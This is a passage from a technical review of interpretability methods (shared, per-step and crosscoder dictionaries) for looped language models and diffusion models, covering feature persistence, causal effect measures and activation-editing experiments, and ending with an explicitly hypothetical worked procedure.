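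Miyanishi and Morimura also compared how local each latent's effect was with how local the model's derivatives were at the same position. The correlation was 0.48 for HRM on Sudoku and 0.51 for TRM on ARC-AGI, but close to zero for both models on mazes. Results from derivative-based tools, such as the Jacobian lens, may therefore not predict results from a dictionary.

### Diffusion models as reused networks

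A diffusion model creates an image from random noise by applying the same denoising network many times, often 50. At each step, the network takes the current noisy image, the remaining noise level and usually a text prompt. It predicts the noise, and a fixed rule removes some of it. Researchers train autoencoders on the activations inside the network, so each denoising step counts as one iteration.

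Diffusion models are only partly comparable to looped transformers, because only the partly denoised image passes from one step to the next and the network computes its internal activations afresh each time. If a latent stays active for 50 steps, the network must have recomputed its feature 50 times. A looped transformer passes on its hidden state, so it can store features as well as recompute them. A diffusion model does receive the prompt at every denoising step, which resembles input injection in a looped transformer.

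Unlike Huginn, a diffusion model is also given the current step as input, so it can learn to behave differently at different noise levels. Its other input changes from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture. Both differences should make it harder to share one dictionary across steps. If sharing works anyway, that is mildly encouraging for looped transformers, but a failure could be due to the changing noise level.

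Published work on diffusion models has handled steps in different ways. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled model that can produce an image in a single step. It therefore had no data from multiple steps to pool, though Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, describe it as reusing a dictionary from one step. They also report that *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a separate dictionary at each timestep, then related their features to each other.

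Other researchers trained one dictionary on activations from multiple steps. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) describes two such methods. SAeUron trains a dictionary on a single block's activations from all steps, without including the step as an input. TIDE also shares a dictionary across steps, but first scales and shifts the activations by amounts that depend on the step.

Earlier work found that multi-step models determine an image's composition before its materials and style. *One-Step is Enough* found a similar order across the layers of a single pass in SDXL Turbo. A one-step model may therefore do in its early and late layers what a 50-step model does in its early and late steps. If so, a dictionary trained on one layer of the one-step model could miss features that appear at the same layer of the 50-step model.

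### Four designs on Stable Diffusion

Yeung and colleagues come closest to comparing the three designs on one reused network. They generated 50,000 training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 steps each, and recorded what one attention layer in the middle of the network added at six of those steps. Each image provided 64 trajectories, one for each position on an 8 × 8 grid, and each activation had 1,280 dimensions.

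They trained these dictionaries, among others:

- **Per-step.** A separate dictionary of 640 latents for each of the six steps.
- **Shared.** One dictionary of 3,840 latents, applied to each step separately.
- **Whole-trajectory.** One dictionary of 3,840 latents that reads all six activations joined into one vector. This is an acausal crosscoder under another name, since each latent has one activation per trajectory and a different decoder vector for each step.
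- **ReSAE.** The same design, but trained on the first activation and on what a linear map can't predict of each later one.

ReSAE applies the method of Poduval and colleagues to denoising steps, but uses a single code for the whole trajectory. The per-step dictionaries in the main comparison were also trained on prediction residuals, so they differ slightly from the per-iteration dictionaries described earlier.

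| | Per-step, on residuals | Shared | Crosscoder | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per trajectory | 60 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 9.8 million | 9.8 million | 59 million | 59 million |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Detecting a prompt switch, all latents | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
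| Detecting a prompt switch, five latents | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The weight counts are calculated from the dictionary sizes. ReSAE also needs a linear map for each position and transition, which adds about 524 million parameters. Most of these come from using a separate map for each position in the image. Yeung and colleagues used one set of maps for all positions when they applied ReSAE to a diffusion transformer.

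The crosscoder reconstructed the activations best, but the shared dictionary came close with a sixth of the weights. The comparison counted active latents over the whole trajectory, so the shared dictionary could use an average of only eight at each step, or 48 in total, while all 50 of the crosscoder's active latents could contribute to every step. Counting this way suits a short description of the whole trajectory, but it left the shared dictionary with far fewer latents for reconstructing each state.

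The small gap suggests that directions in this layer don't change enough between steps to make sharing work much worse. But Yeung and colleagues first standardised the activations, subtracting each coordinate's average at each step and dividing by its standard deviation there. Because these standard deviations can differ across coordinates and steps, one shared latent can point in somewhat different directions at different steps when mapped back to the original activations. The result supports sharing after standardisation, but doesn't show how well a shared dictionary would work without it.

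The activations over the 50 steps fell into an early group of roughly 10 to 15 steps and a much longer later group, within which they differed mainly in scale. Reusing a rescaled activation from up to nine steps earlier gave an average relative squared error of 14%, which rose to 41% for activations from up to 24 steps earlier. A dictionary trained at one late step should therefore transfer fairly well to neighbouring steps if one adjusts the scale, though this is inferred from the activations rather than measured.

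### Changing the prompt partway through

Yeung and colleagues tested whether a dictionary records when something happens, which reconstruction doesn't show. They generated images from 290 pairs of prompts, switching from the first prompt to the second at one of four steps. They recorded how each dictionary's code differed from the code for an unswitched image, and trained a linear classifier to identify the step at which the prompt switched, which guessing would get right 25% of the time.

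The crosscoder's accuracy was 31%, only slightly better than chance, and that small advantage came from the size of the change, since an earlier switch alters the image more. When Yeung and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, the crosscoder's accuracy fell to 27%, while ReSAE's rose to 54%. Reading the time of the switch directly from the decoder profiles of the five latents that changed most gave the right answer for 60% of images with ReSAE and 25% with the crosscoder, for which the answer was nearly always the first transition.

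This is an empirical example of the timing problem implied by the crosscoder's equations. ReSAE has the same limitation, but its training encourages separate latents for different start times. In ReSAE, 64% of latents had at least three fifths of their profile on a single transition, compared with 4% in the crosscoder. The drawback is that one concept may need several latents, depending on when it appears.

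The shared dictionary's accuracy of 35% is misleading. The switched and unswitched images started from the same noise, and Yeung and colleagues used a sampler that adds no further randomness, so the two runs should be identical until the switch. A shared dictionary encodes each step separately, so its latent activations should also be identical until then and diverge afterwards. Anyone comparing the two time courses could find the switch at the first difference. The low score therefore reflects the linear classifier, or how the test summarised the codes, more than a lack of information in the dictionary. A linear classifier scored only 51% even on the original activations, which should determine the answer completely.

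The same argument applies to the per-step dictionaries, which scored highest at 63%. They showed when the image changed, but they couldn't show whether the same feature was present before and after the change, because the latents in different steps' dictionaries aren't connected.

Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on a diffusion transformer, switching the object class instead of a prompt. They compared ReSAE with a shared dictionary, modelled on TIDE, that receives the step number. The two reconstructed the activations about equally well. Using five latents, the researchers found the switch 62% of the time with ReSAE and 54% with the shared dictionary, where chance was 33%. All these results come from one trained copy of each dictionary at one layer of each model, so small differences between designs may not be reliable.

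### One dictionary for 50 steps and four blocks

SharedSAE goes further and uses one dictionary for all 50 steps and four attention blocks of the image model SDXL 1.0. It has 10,240 latents, of which 20 can be active at once. Lei and Yao adapt it to each block with a small low-rank matrix and adapt it to each step by changing the encoder:

u = E(adapted input) + (a bias for the step) + (a small correction for the block and step).

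The dictionary then applies ReLU, keeps the 20 largest values of u and decodes them with the same vectors at every step. The step can therefore make a latent easier or harder to activate, but it can't change the latent's direction. A shared dictionary for a looped transformer could similarly have a separate encoder bias for each iteration. With 32,768 latents and four iterations, this would add only 131,072 parameters to the dictionary's 134.2 million weights.

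SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained on average. The separate dictionaries from *One-Step is Enough* left 49.2% unexplained at the same four blocks and had almost four times as many parameters in total. Lei and Yao present this as an advantage of sharing, but their comparison also changes the model, the number of steps and the training method, because they ran the separate dictionaries on SDXL Turbo with one step, as the dictionaries' developers intended. A fair baseline would be separate dictionaries trained on SDXL 1.0 with the same number of active latents.

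Lei and Yao also retrained SharedSAE without any information about the step. They chose the ten latents most associated with a concept, such as a horse, in different periods of the run and measured how much the selections overlapped. Removing the step information lowered the overlap only from 0.735 to 0.720, so one dictionary seems to identify a concept about as consistently without it. But this test only compares which latents stand out, and they don't report how reconstruction changed.

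The top latents for each concept still changed over time. At the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's top five latents and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run, and it also declined at the other three blocks. Every step used the same dictionary, so the change can't come from training dictionaries separately. The network may replace one feature with another, or one feature may change direction and move from one latent to the next. For concepts such as trains and horses, latents at the earliest block activated first and faded while others at a later block grew stronger, so some of the change is also in which block represents the concept.

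In SharedSAE, Lei and Yao remove a concept from an image by comparing activations on prompts with and without it. They choose the ten latents per block that differ most, excluding any that are active more than 90% of the time. They then subtract those latents' contributions from the real activations, so the dictionary's reconstruction error never enters the network. Of 139 generated images in which an automatic detector had found nudity or other exposed body parts, one still triggered the detector after the edit.

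So a small set of latents chosen for their relation to a concept can have a large and specific effect across the steps of a reused network. The evidence is limited because Lei and Yao don't compare their ten latents with ten random ones. They also multiply what they subtract by 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts, and a strong enough edit could disrupt an image even if the latents weren't very specific. A small set also isn't always enough. In their style experiments, even 50 latents per block weakened styles such as cyberpunk without removing them.

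### The state of the evidence on looped language models

There seems to be no published sparse autoencoder, transcoder or crosscoder for Huginn, Ouro or any other looped language model, and therefore no comparison of the three designs on such a model. New work appears quickly, so a study could easily have gone unnoticed, especially one on transcoders or crosscoders. The available studies of these models use other tools, such as the lenses of Wang and Reid.

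Researchers can already collect the necessary states. *The Ignition Index* (2026) records Huginn's activations at every iteration and treats the iterations as "pseudo-layers" to plot how accuracy changes with depth. The same recordings could train all three kinds of dictionary.

So far, the evidence comes from models that each differ from looped language models in an important way. HRM and TRM also pass on a hidden state, but their states have only 512 dimensions, they work on a few kinds of puzzle, and nobody has compared the designs on them. A language model presumably needs many more features, which would be harder for a shared dictionary to represent. The designs have been compared on Stable Diffusion, but it recomputes its activations at every step and is given the timestep. The crosscoder's trouble with timing is the finding most likely to carry over to looped language models, because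 it follows from the equations and doesn't depend on noise or images. The shared dictionary's good reconstruction is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how directions change in a particular network.

Ouro can stop after any of its four loops, so a pooled dataset may contain a different mix of states from the one the model computes in use, a problem that fixed-length diffusion runs avoid. Wang and Reid found that Ouro's exit gate assigns average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to the four loops. If the model stopped at these rates, every token would have a state at loop 1, but only 97% would have one at loop 2, 83% at loop 3 and 49% at loop 4. States from the last loop would then make up about 15% of the states computed, compared with 25% in a dataset that runs every token through all four loops. A dictionary trained on the full runs would still apply to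 early exits, but its average error on that dataset would give the last loop more weight than it has in use.

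## Telling whether a feature persists, emerges or fades

A latent's activity over several iterations doesn't show whether the model stored the feature or recomputed it each time, nor whether the feature still influences the answer. A feature can therefore persist by one measure, such as activity, but not by another, such as influence on the answer.

### Activation, direction and effect

Three quantities can change between iterations for a feature i on a given token. The activation a_i(t) is how strongly the feature is present at iteration t. The direction d_i(t) is the vector that represents the feature in the state. The causal effect E_i(t) is how much the output changes when we remove the feature at iteration t and let the model continue normally.

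The words "persist", "emerge" and "fade" apply most naturally to activation. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, define emergence and disappearance for features of an image classifier over 300 epochs of training (passes through the data). With iterations in place of epochs, their definitions become:

- A feature emerges at the first iteration where a_i(t) rises above a threshold and stays there for k iterations in a row.
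- It fades at the first later iteration where a_i(t) drops to the threshold or below for k iterations in a row, provided it doesn't emerge again.
- It persists between those two points, or to the end of the run if it never fades.

A feature that is already active in the starting state, such as one in Ouro's token embeddings, can persist without having emerged. Järve and colleagues set each feature's threshold at half its highest similarity score, excluding its comparison with itself. For a time course, a similar threshold would be half the latent's usual peak, measured over many tokens.

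Requiring k iterations in a row keeps brief changes from counting, but it can misclassify features in short runs. Järve and colleagues treat every epoch after the last one as inactive. Under the same rule, with k = 2 and Ouro's four loops, a feature that first appeared in loop 4 could never count as emerging, while a feature missing only from loop 4 would count as having faded. For Ouro, it seems better to use k = 1 and check the result on several versions of the prompt.

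Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, avoid this problem by defining convergence time as the first loop from which the answer at a given position keeps its final value. The equivalent for a latent is the first iteration from which it stays on, or stays off, for the rest of the run.

Their experiments also show why one shouldn't average time courses across positions before looking for emergence. They trained small looped transformers, with up to 25 million parameters, to compute the running product of a sequence of elements from a mathematical group at every position. Models trained with as many loops as positions solved one more position per loop. A latent for "this position's product is known" would switch on at loop 1 for the first position and at loop 32 for the 32nd. Its average activation over the 32 positions would rise in a straight line,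 even though it would switch on suddenly at each position.

### Comparing the tracking methods

The three dictionary designs provide different evidence of persistence, and each can create the appearance of a change that didn't happen:

| | Shared dictionary | Crosscoder | Per-iteration dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one reads | activation at each iteration | decoder norm profile | matches between decoder vectors |
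| Separate timing for each token | yes | no | yes, once matched |
| If the direction changes | one latent fades as another emerges | decoder vectors turn | match fails |
| Other causes of apparent fading | competition under TopK, poor reconstruction | one latent covering only part of a run | training noise |

For a shared dictionary, a simple precaution is to record the encoder's values before TopK sets any to zero. If a latent's value stays at 1.5 while its rank drops from 30th to 40th, a dictionary that keeps only the top 32 latents will set it to zero even though the feature hasn't weakened.

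A crosscoder's profile can't show when a feature emerged on a particular token. Functional coherence measures how many layers a latent reads from, not how long its feature lasts, so it doesn't help either.

For per-iteration dictionaries, the obvious method is to take a latent's decoder vector at iteration t and find the most similar one at iteration t′:

match_i(t → t′) = the largest cosine between d_i(t) and any d_j(t′).

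Accepting a pair only if each latent is the other's best match prevents several latents from being matched to the same partner. Some similarity is due to chance: among 32,768 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the best match for any given vector has a cosine of about 0.09. Real decoder vectors aren't random, so a better baseline is the match between two dictionaries trained on the same iteration with different seeds. Missed matches also accumulate across loops. If each match between neighbouring loops had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, only 12.5% of truly persistent features would have an unbroken chain across Ouro's four loops. The real figure would probably be higher, because common features are more likely than rare ones to appear in both of two training runs.

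Järve and colleagues match features by activation instead of direction. They take an autoencoder trained at a reference epoch and layer and apply it to the states from another epoch and layer. For each latent, they rank the images by its activation in each place and correlate the two rankings. A low correlation could mean that the feature disappeared, or that it rotated, shifted or split. So they also train a separate autoencoder at the second place and look for the latent there with the most similar ranking. The final score is the higher of the two correlations.

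Taking the higher score reduces the risk of missing a feature that is still there, but it makes false persistence more likely, because two different features that occur on the same images can count as one. For a looped model, reporting both scores would be more informative. If the shared encoder fails to detect a feature but a separately trained dictionary finds a latent that responds to the same tokens, a likely explanation is that the feature's direction changed.

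None of these methods reveals much about a state that has already settled. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the state reaches a fixed point, any dictionary's activations and any attribution graph must stay the same at every later loop, because the encoder receives the same input each time. They trained 64 small looped models that all solved their training-length problems perfectly. Skipping one loop left every solved example correct in all 50 models that had enough solved examples to test, yet the models' success on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Similarity between late loops revealed almost nothing about how the models had reached their answers.

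A latent active from iteration 4 to iteration 32 is much weaker evidence of persistence than 29 independent observations would be. If the token's state settles at iteration 8, only the latent's activity in the first few of those iterations could have been different, because the state barely changes after that.

### Relative indirect effects

Activation and direction don't show whether the model uses a feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, developed a measure of this for features that change over a language model's training. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of two or three checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They then tested subject–verb agreement, where one next token is grammatical and another isn't. For a prompt x, let

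m(x) = log p(wrong token) − log p(correct token).

A latent's indirect effect at checkpoint c is the change in m when its activation there becomes zero:

IE_i(c) = m(x with latent i removed) − m(x).

A positive value means that the latent was helping the model choose the correct token. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_i(c) = |IE_i(c)| / (sum of |IE_i| over all checkpoints).

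In Pythia-1B, a latent that detects the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A latent that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all of its effect on the task came at the last checkpoint.

Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate the effects of all latents at once. For each latent, they average the gradient of m at ten points between zero and the latent's real activation, then multiply the average by the change in activation.

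To test the measure, they removed the ten most important latents for each task individually and calculated the ratio of each removal's effects at two checkpoints. The rank correlation between this ratio and RelIE averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative decoder norms. The test inherently favours RelIE, because RelIE estimates the effects that the removals measure. It is more surprising that decoder norms, which contain no information about the task, predict fairly well at which checkpoint a latent matters more, at least among latents already known to be important.

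### Adapting the measure to iterations

Two checkpoints are separate networks with separate outputs, so removing a latent from one can't affect the other. Two iterations belong to the same run. If someone removes a feature at iteration 2, iteration 3 receives the altered state and may write the feature again. The measure therefore has to specify a set S of iterations at which the feature is removed:

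E_i(S) = m(run with a_i(t) d_i(t) subtracted from h(t) for every t in S) − m(unmodified run).

Subtracting the feature from the real state keeps the dictionary's reconstruction error out of the result. For a shared dictionary, a_i(t) should be the activation in the modified run, measured just before the subtraction. Using the activation from the original run could subtract a feature that is already gone and push the state in the opposite direction.

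The relative effect of one iteration is then |E_i({t})| divided by the sum of these values over all iterations. This measure alone would be misleading for Ouro. Wang and Reid took 42 prompts that Ouro-2.6B answered correctly and removed the direction of a concept needed for the answer. Removing it in loop 2 alone changed no answers, so loop 2 would have a relative effect of zero. Removing it in loop 4 alone changed 10 answers, and removing it in loops 2 to 4 changed 12. The concept may not have been needed in loop 2, or later loops may have repaired the damage. Comparing E_i({2}) with E_i({2, 3, 4}) alone doesn't settle this, because the difference could come entirely from loop 4. One also has to check whether the latent becomes active again in loop 3.

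The cut-offs need to change too. With two checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues call a latent specific to one of them if its relative effect is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and shared otherwise. An equal share is 0.25 for four iterations and about 0.06 for 16, so a latent with the same effect at every iteration would always fall below 0.3. Shares also omit the size and sign of the effect. Effects of 0.01 and 0.01 give the same shares as effects of 2 and −2, although the first latent hardly matters and the second helps at one iteration and hurts at the other. Reporting the signed effects alongside the shares is safer.

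### When concepts become readable

So far, the evidence on timing in looped language models comes from lenses. Wang and Reid read the middle layers of each Ouro loop with that loop's own Jacobian lens, and they read the ends of loops with the model's output layer.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top word at the end of every loop. For the riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, the middle layers of loop 1 gave only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in loop 2 and remained readable in loops 3 and 4. For 47 + 38, the answer settled in the middle layers only in loop 4, though part of it, "eighty", was already readable at the end of loop 2.

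Another version of the riddle, which asked about the currency before 2002, gives an example of fading. Wang and Reid approximated each state as a sum of word directions and counted the places, meaning combinations of layer and token position, where a word contributed substantially. "Euro" peaked in loop 2 and then fell from 259 places to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the run. Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". These counts measure how widely a concept is spread through a loop, so a drop could mean that the concept appears in fewer places but hasn't weakened in those that remain.

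When Huginn was given a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by iteration 2 or 3 and stayed readable through all 16 iterations. The original boot riddle produced only a weak, late answer. On the version about 2002, Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro", and words for Italy or its currency contributed substantially in only five places in the whole run.

Harder questions seem to need more iterations in both models, which fits the timing problem for crosscoders, but each of these timings comes from a single prompt. A word can also be moderately active for some iterations before it outranks other words, so the iteration at which it becomes readable is at best a late estimate of when it emerged.

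Unevenly spaced lens targets can also distort timing. When Wang and Reid read Huginn with only four targets, the uneven spacing made content seem to accumulate. With a target at every iteration, they counted 5 places in the first iteration and between 31 and 44 in each of eleven consecutive iterations in the middle of the run.

A shared dictionary trained mostly on late states could produce the same illusion, because more latents may seem to emerge as the states become more like those it was trained on. Plotting explained variance for each iteration beside the number of active latents would help detect this problem. If both rise at the same iterations, the increase in active latents should count as only weak evidence of emergence.

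### Cutting and swapping Huginn's input

Wang and Reid tested whether Huginn stores an answer such as "Tokyo" or keeps recomputing it. They changed the injected input partway through a 16-iteration run and left the current state alone. If the state stored the answer, the change should have done little harm.

They first removed the injection from iteration 8 onward. The median rank of the answer in the lens readout had held at 11 until then, but it worsened to 2,749 at iteration 8 and later to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. They also tried weakening the injection instead of removing it. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the next token changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four iterations were affected. At three quarters strength, the next token stayed the same for seven or eight of them.

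This is strong evidence that the core depends on the injected input, but only moderate evidence that the state stores nothing. Huginn never trained without injection, so removing it may have disrupted the core's computation in general, including any mechanism that would have preserved the answer.

Swapping the injected encoding avoids that problem. Wang and Reid replaced it with the encoding of another prompt of the same length that differed by one word. They swapped three pairs of prompts in both directions, starting at several iterations. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap began as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top of the ranking within about four.

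The best explanation is therefore that Huginn's answers seem to persist because the model keeps recomputing them, with a memory of about two iterations. A model that stored its answer but overwrote it when the input changed would behave similarly after a swap, so only the cut is evidence against that possibility. In either case, a "Tokyo" latent that stayed equally active across Huginn's iterations wouldn't be evidence of long-term storage.

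Other looped models can store results. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored state with a wrong one at positions where a model had already computed the running product, then let the remaining loops run. In three of the four models, the damage to that position's answer was 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these models were using a value they had computed once. In the fourth, the damage was 0.02 because the model repaired the value. A latent for the running product could have had the same flat time course in all four models before the intervention.

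### Edits that Ouro undoes

Ouro has no injected input to cut, so Wang and Reid edited concepts inside the loops. In each of 192 trials, they replaced the state's component along one concept's lens direction with another concept's and checked whether the answer changed to match the new concept. They edited the middle layers of one loop at a time, or of loops 2, 3 and 4 together.

| Loops edited | Answers changed | Countries | Months | Animals |
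|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| 3 only | 29% | not given | not given | not given |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

A fourth category, numbers, never changed under any condition.

Single-loop edits failed for different reasons. In failed trials where only loop 2 was edited, later loops undid the edit. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, as the original answer returned to first place. No later loop could undo an edit to loop 4, but by then the original answer was already in first place, and the edit raised the new one only to a median rank of 11.

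Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro has to span all the remaining loops. The overall success rate supports this, but the categories differ a lot. For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well as editing all three, so most of the gain from the extra edits came from months and animals. Wang and Reid suggest that months are harder because the directions for different months are similar, with an average cosine of 0.67. Similarity can't explain the difference between countries and animals, whose averages are close (0.36 and 0.39). Later loops may rebuild some concepts more easily than others.

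The next loop can apparently rebuild one missing direction from related information in the state, but not a whole group. Removing one concept direction in loop 2 left all 42 answers unchanged, whereas removing the ten word directions that best reconstructed each state left only 6 of 42 correct. As a control, removing ten random word directions in all three loops left 37 correct. If a dictionary splits a concept between several latents, removing just one could therefore give a false negative, because the model may restore it from the others. Testing related latents together as well as individually would reduce this risk.

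In Huginn, by contrast, editing only the last stretch of the run changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as editing all three stretches, while editing only the second stretch changed 5. The low totals partly reflect Huginn's weaker performance on the task. Still, the pattern is consistent with Huginn recomputing its answer from the injected input and having enough time to undo an early edit.

### Why these tests edit activations

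In a looped model, deleting the weights that write a feature doesn't directly test whether it emerges at a particular iteration, because a change to the shared weights affects every iteration. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to find feed-forward weights that seemed important in a chosen range of loops, then perturbed them. The damage grew with every loop and was no greater inside the chosen range than outside it.

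Only activation edits can target one iteration while leaving the model's weights shared. Byra and colleagues removed different weight components at different steps of their image classifier. Such a test can show when a component matters, but it requires a different version of the layer at each step, so the steps no longer share the same weights.

### A proposed procedure, worked on one latent

The following proposed procedure combines these methods, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a shared dictionary trained on Huginn has a latent that seems to represent Japan. We ask the model for the capital of the country famous for sushi and run it for 16 iterations.

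1. **Check the dictionary at every iteration.** Record the state at the same core layer each time, using the same starting noise in every run. Explained variance is 0.60 at iteration 1, 0.80 at iteration 2 and 0.85 from then on. The latent's absence at iteration 1 would therefore mean little.

2. **Find when it emerges.** Before TopK, the latent's values are 0, 0.3, 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.0 to the end. Its usual peak is 2.0, so the threshold is 1.0. With k = 2, the latent emerges at iteration 3 and never fades. The state changes by less than 2% per iteration from iteration 7, so the later activity adds little evidence. On 200 other prompts about Japan, the latent emerges between iterations 2 and 6, and this range is more informative than an average time course.

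3. **Check its direction.** Train two separate dictionaries on iteration 4 with different seeds, and one on iteration 12. The two versions of the Japan latent from iteration 4 have a cosine of 0.90 with each other and about 0.88 with the version from iteration 12. The difference is small enough to be training noise, so there is no sign that the direction has changed.

4. **Measure its effect.** Let m be the log-probability of "Beijing" minus that of "Tokyo". Removing the latent at iteration 5 alone raises m by 0.1, removing it from iteration 5 to the end raises m by 2.5, and removing it only at iterations 15 and 16 raises m by 2.4. Removing an equally active but unrelated latent from iteration 5 to the end raises m by 0.1. The Japan latent matters to the answer, but mostly through the last two iterations. Removing it together with nine related latents at iteration 5 raises m by only 0.2,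 so the small effect at that iteration doesn't seem to come from testing too few latents.

5. **Find out what maintains it.** From iteration 8, inject the encoding of an otherwise identical prompt about tacos. The Japan latent falls from 2.0 to 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1 over the next three iterations, a Mexico latent rises, and the answer becomes "Mexico City". The latent persisted because the core kept recomputing it from the prompt. If it had stayed at 2.0 after the swap, the same time course would have been evidence of storage.

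For Ouro, the last step would have to use an edit instead of a swap. One would remove the latent in loop 2, along with any related latents, and check whether it becomes active again in loop 3. If it does, the model rebuilt it from other information in the state. If it stays inactive in loops 3 and 4, and an unrelated removal of the same size doesn't switch it off, its later activity probably depended on the copy in loop 2.
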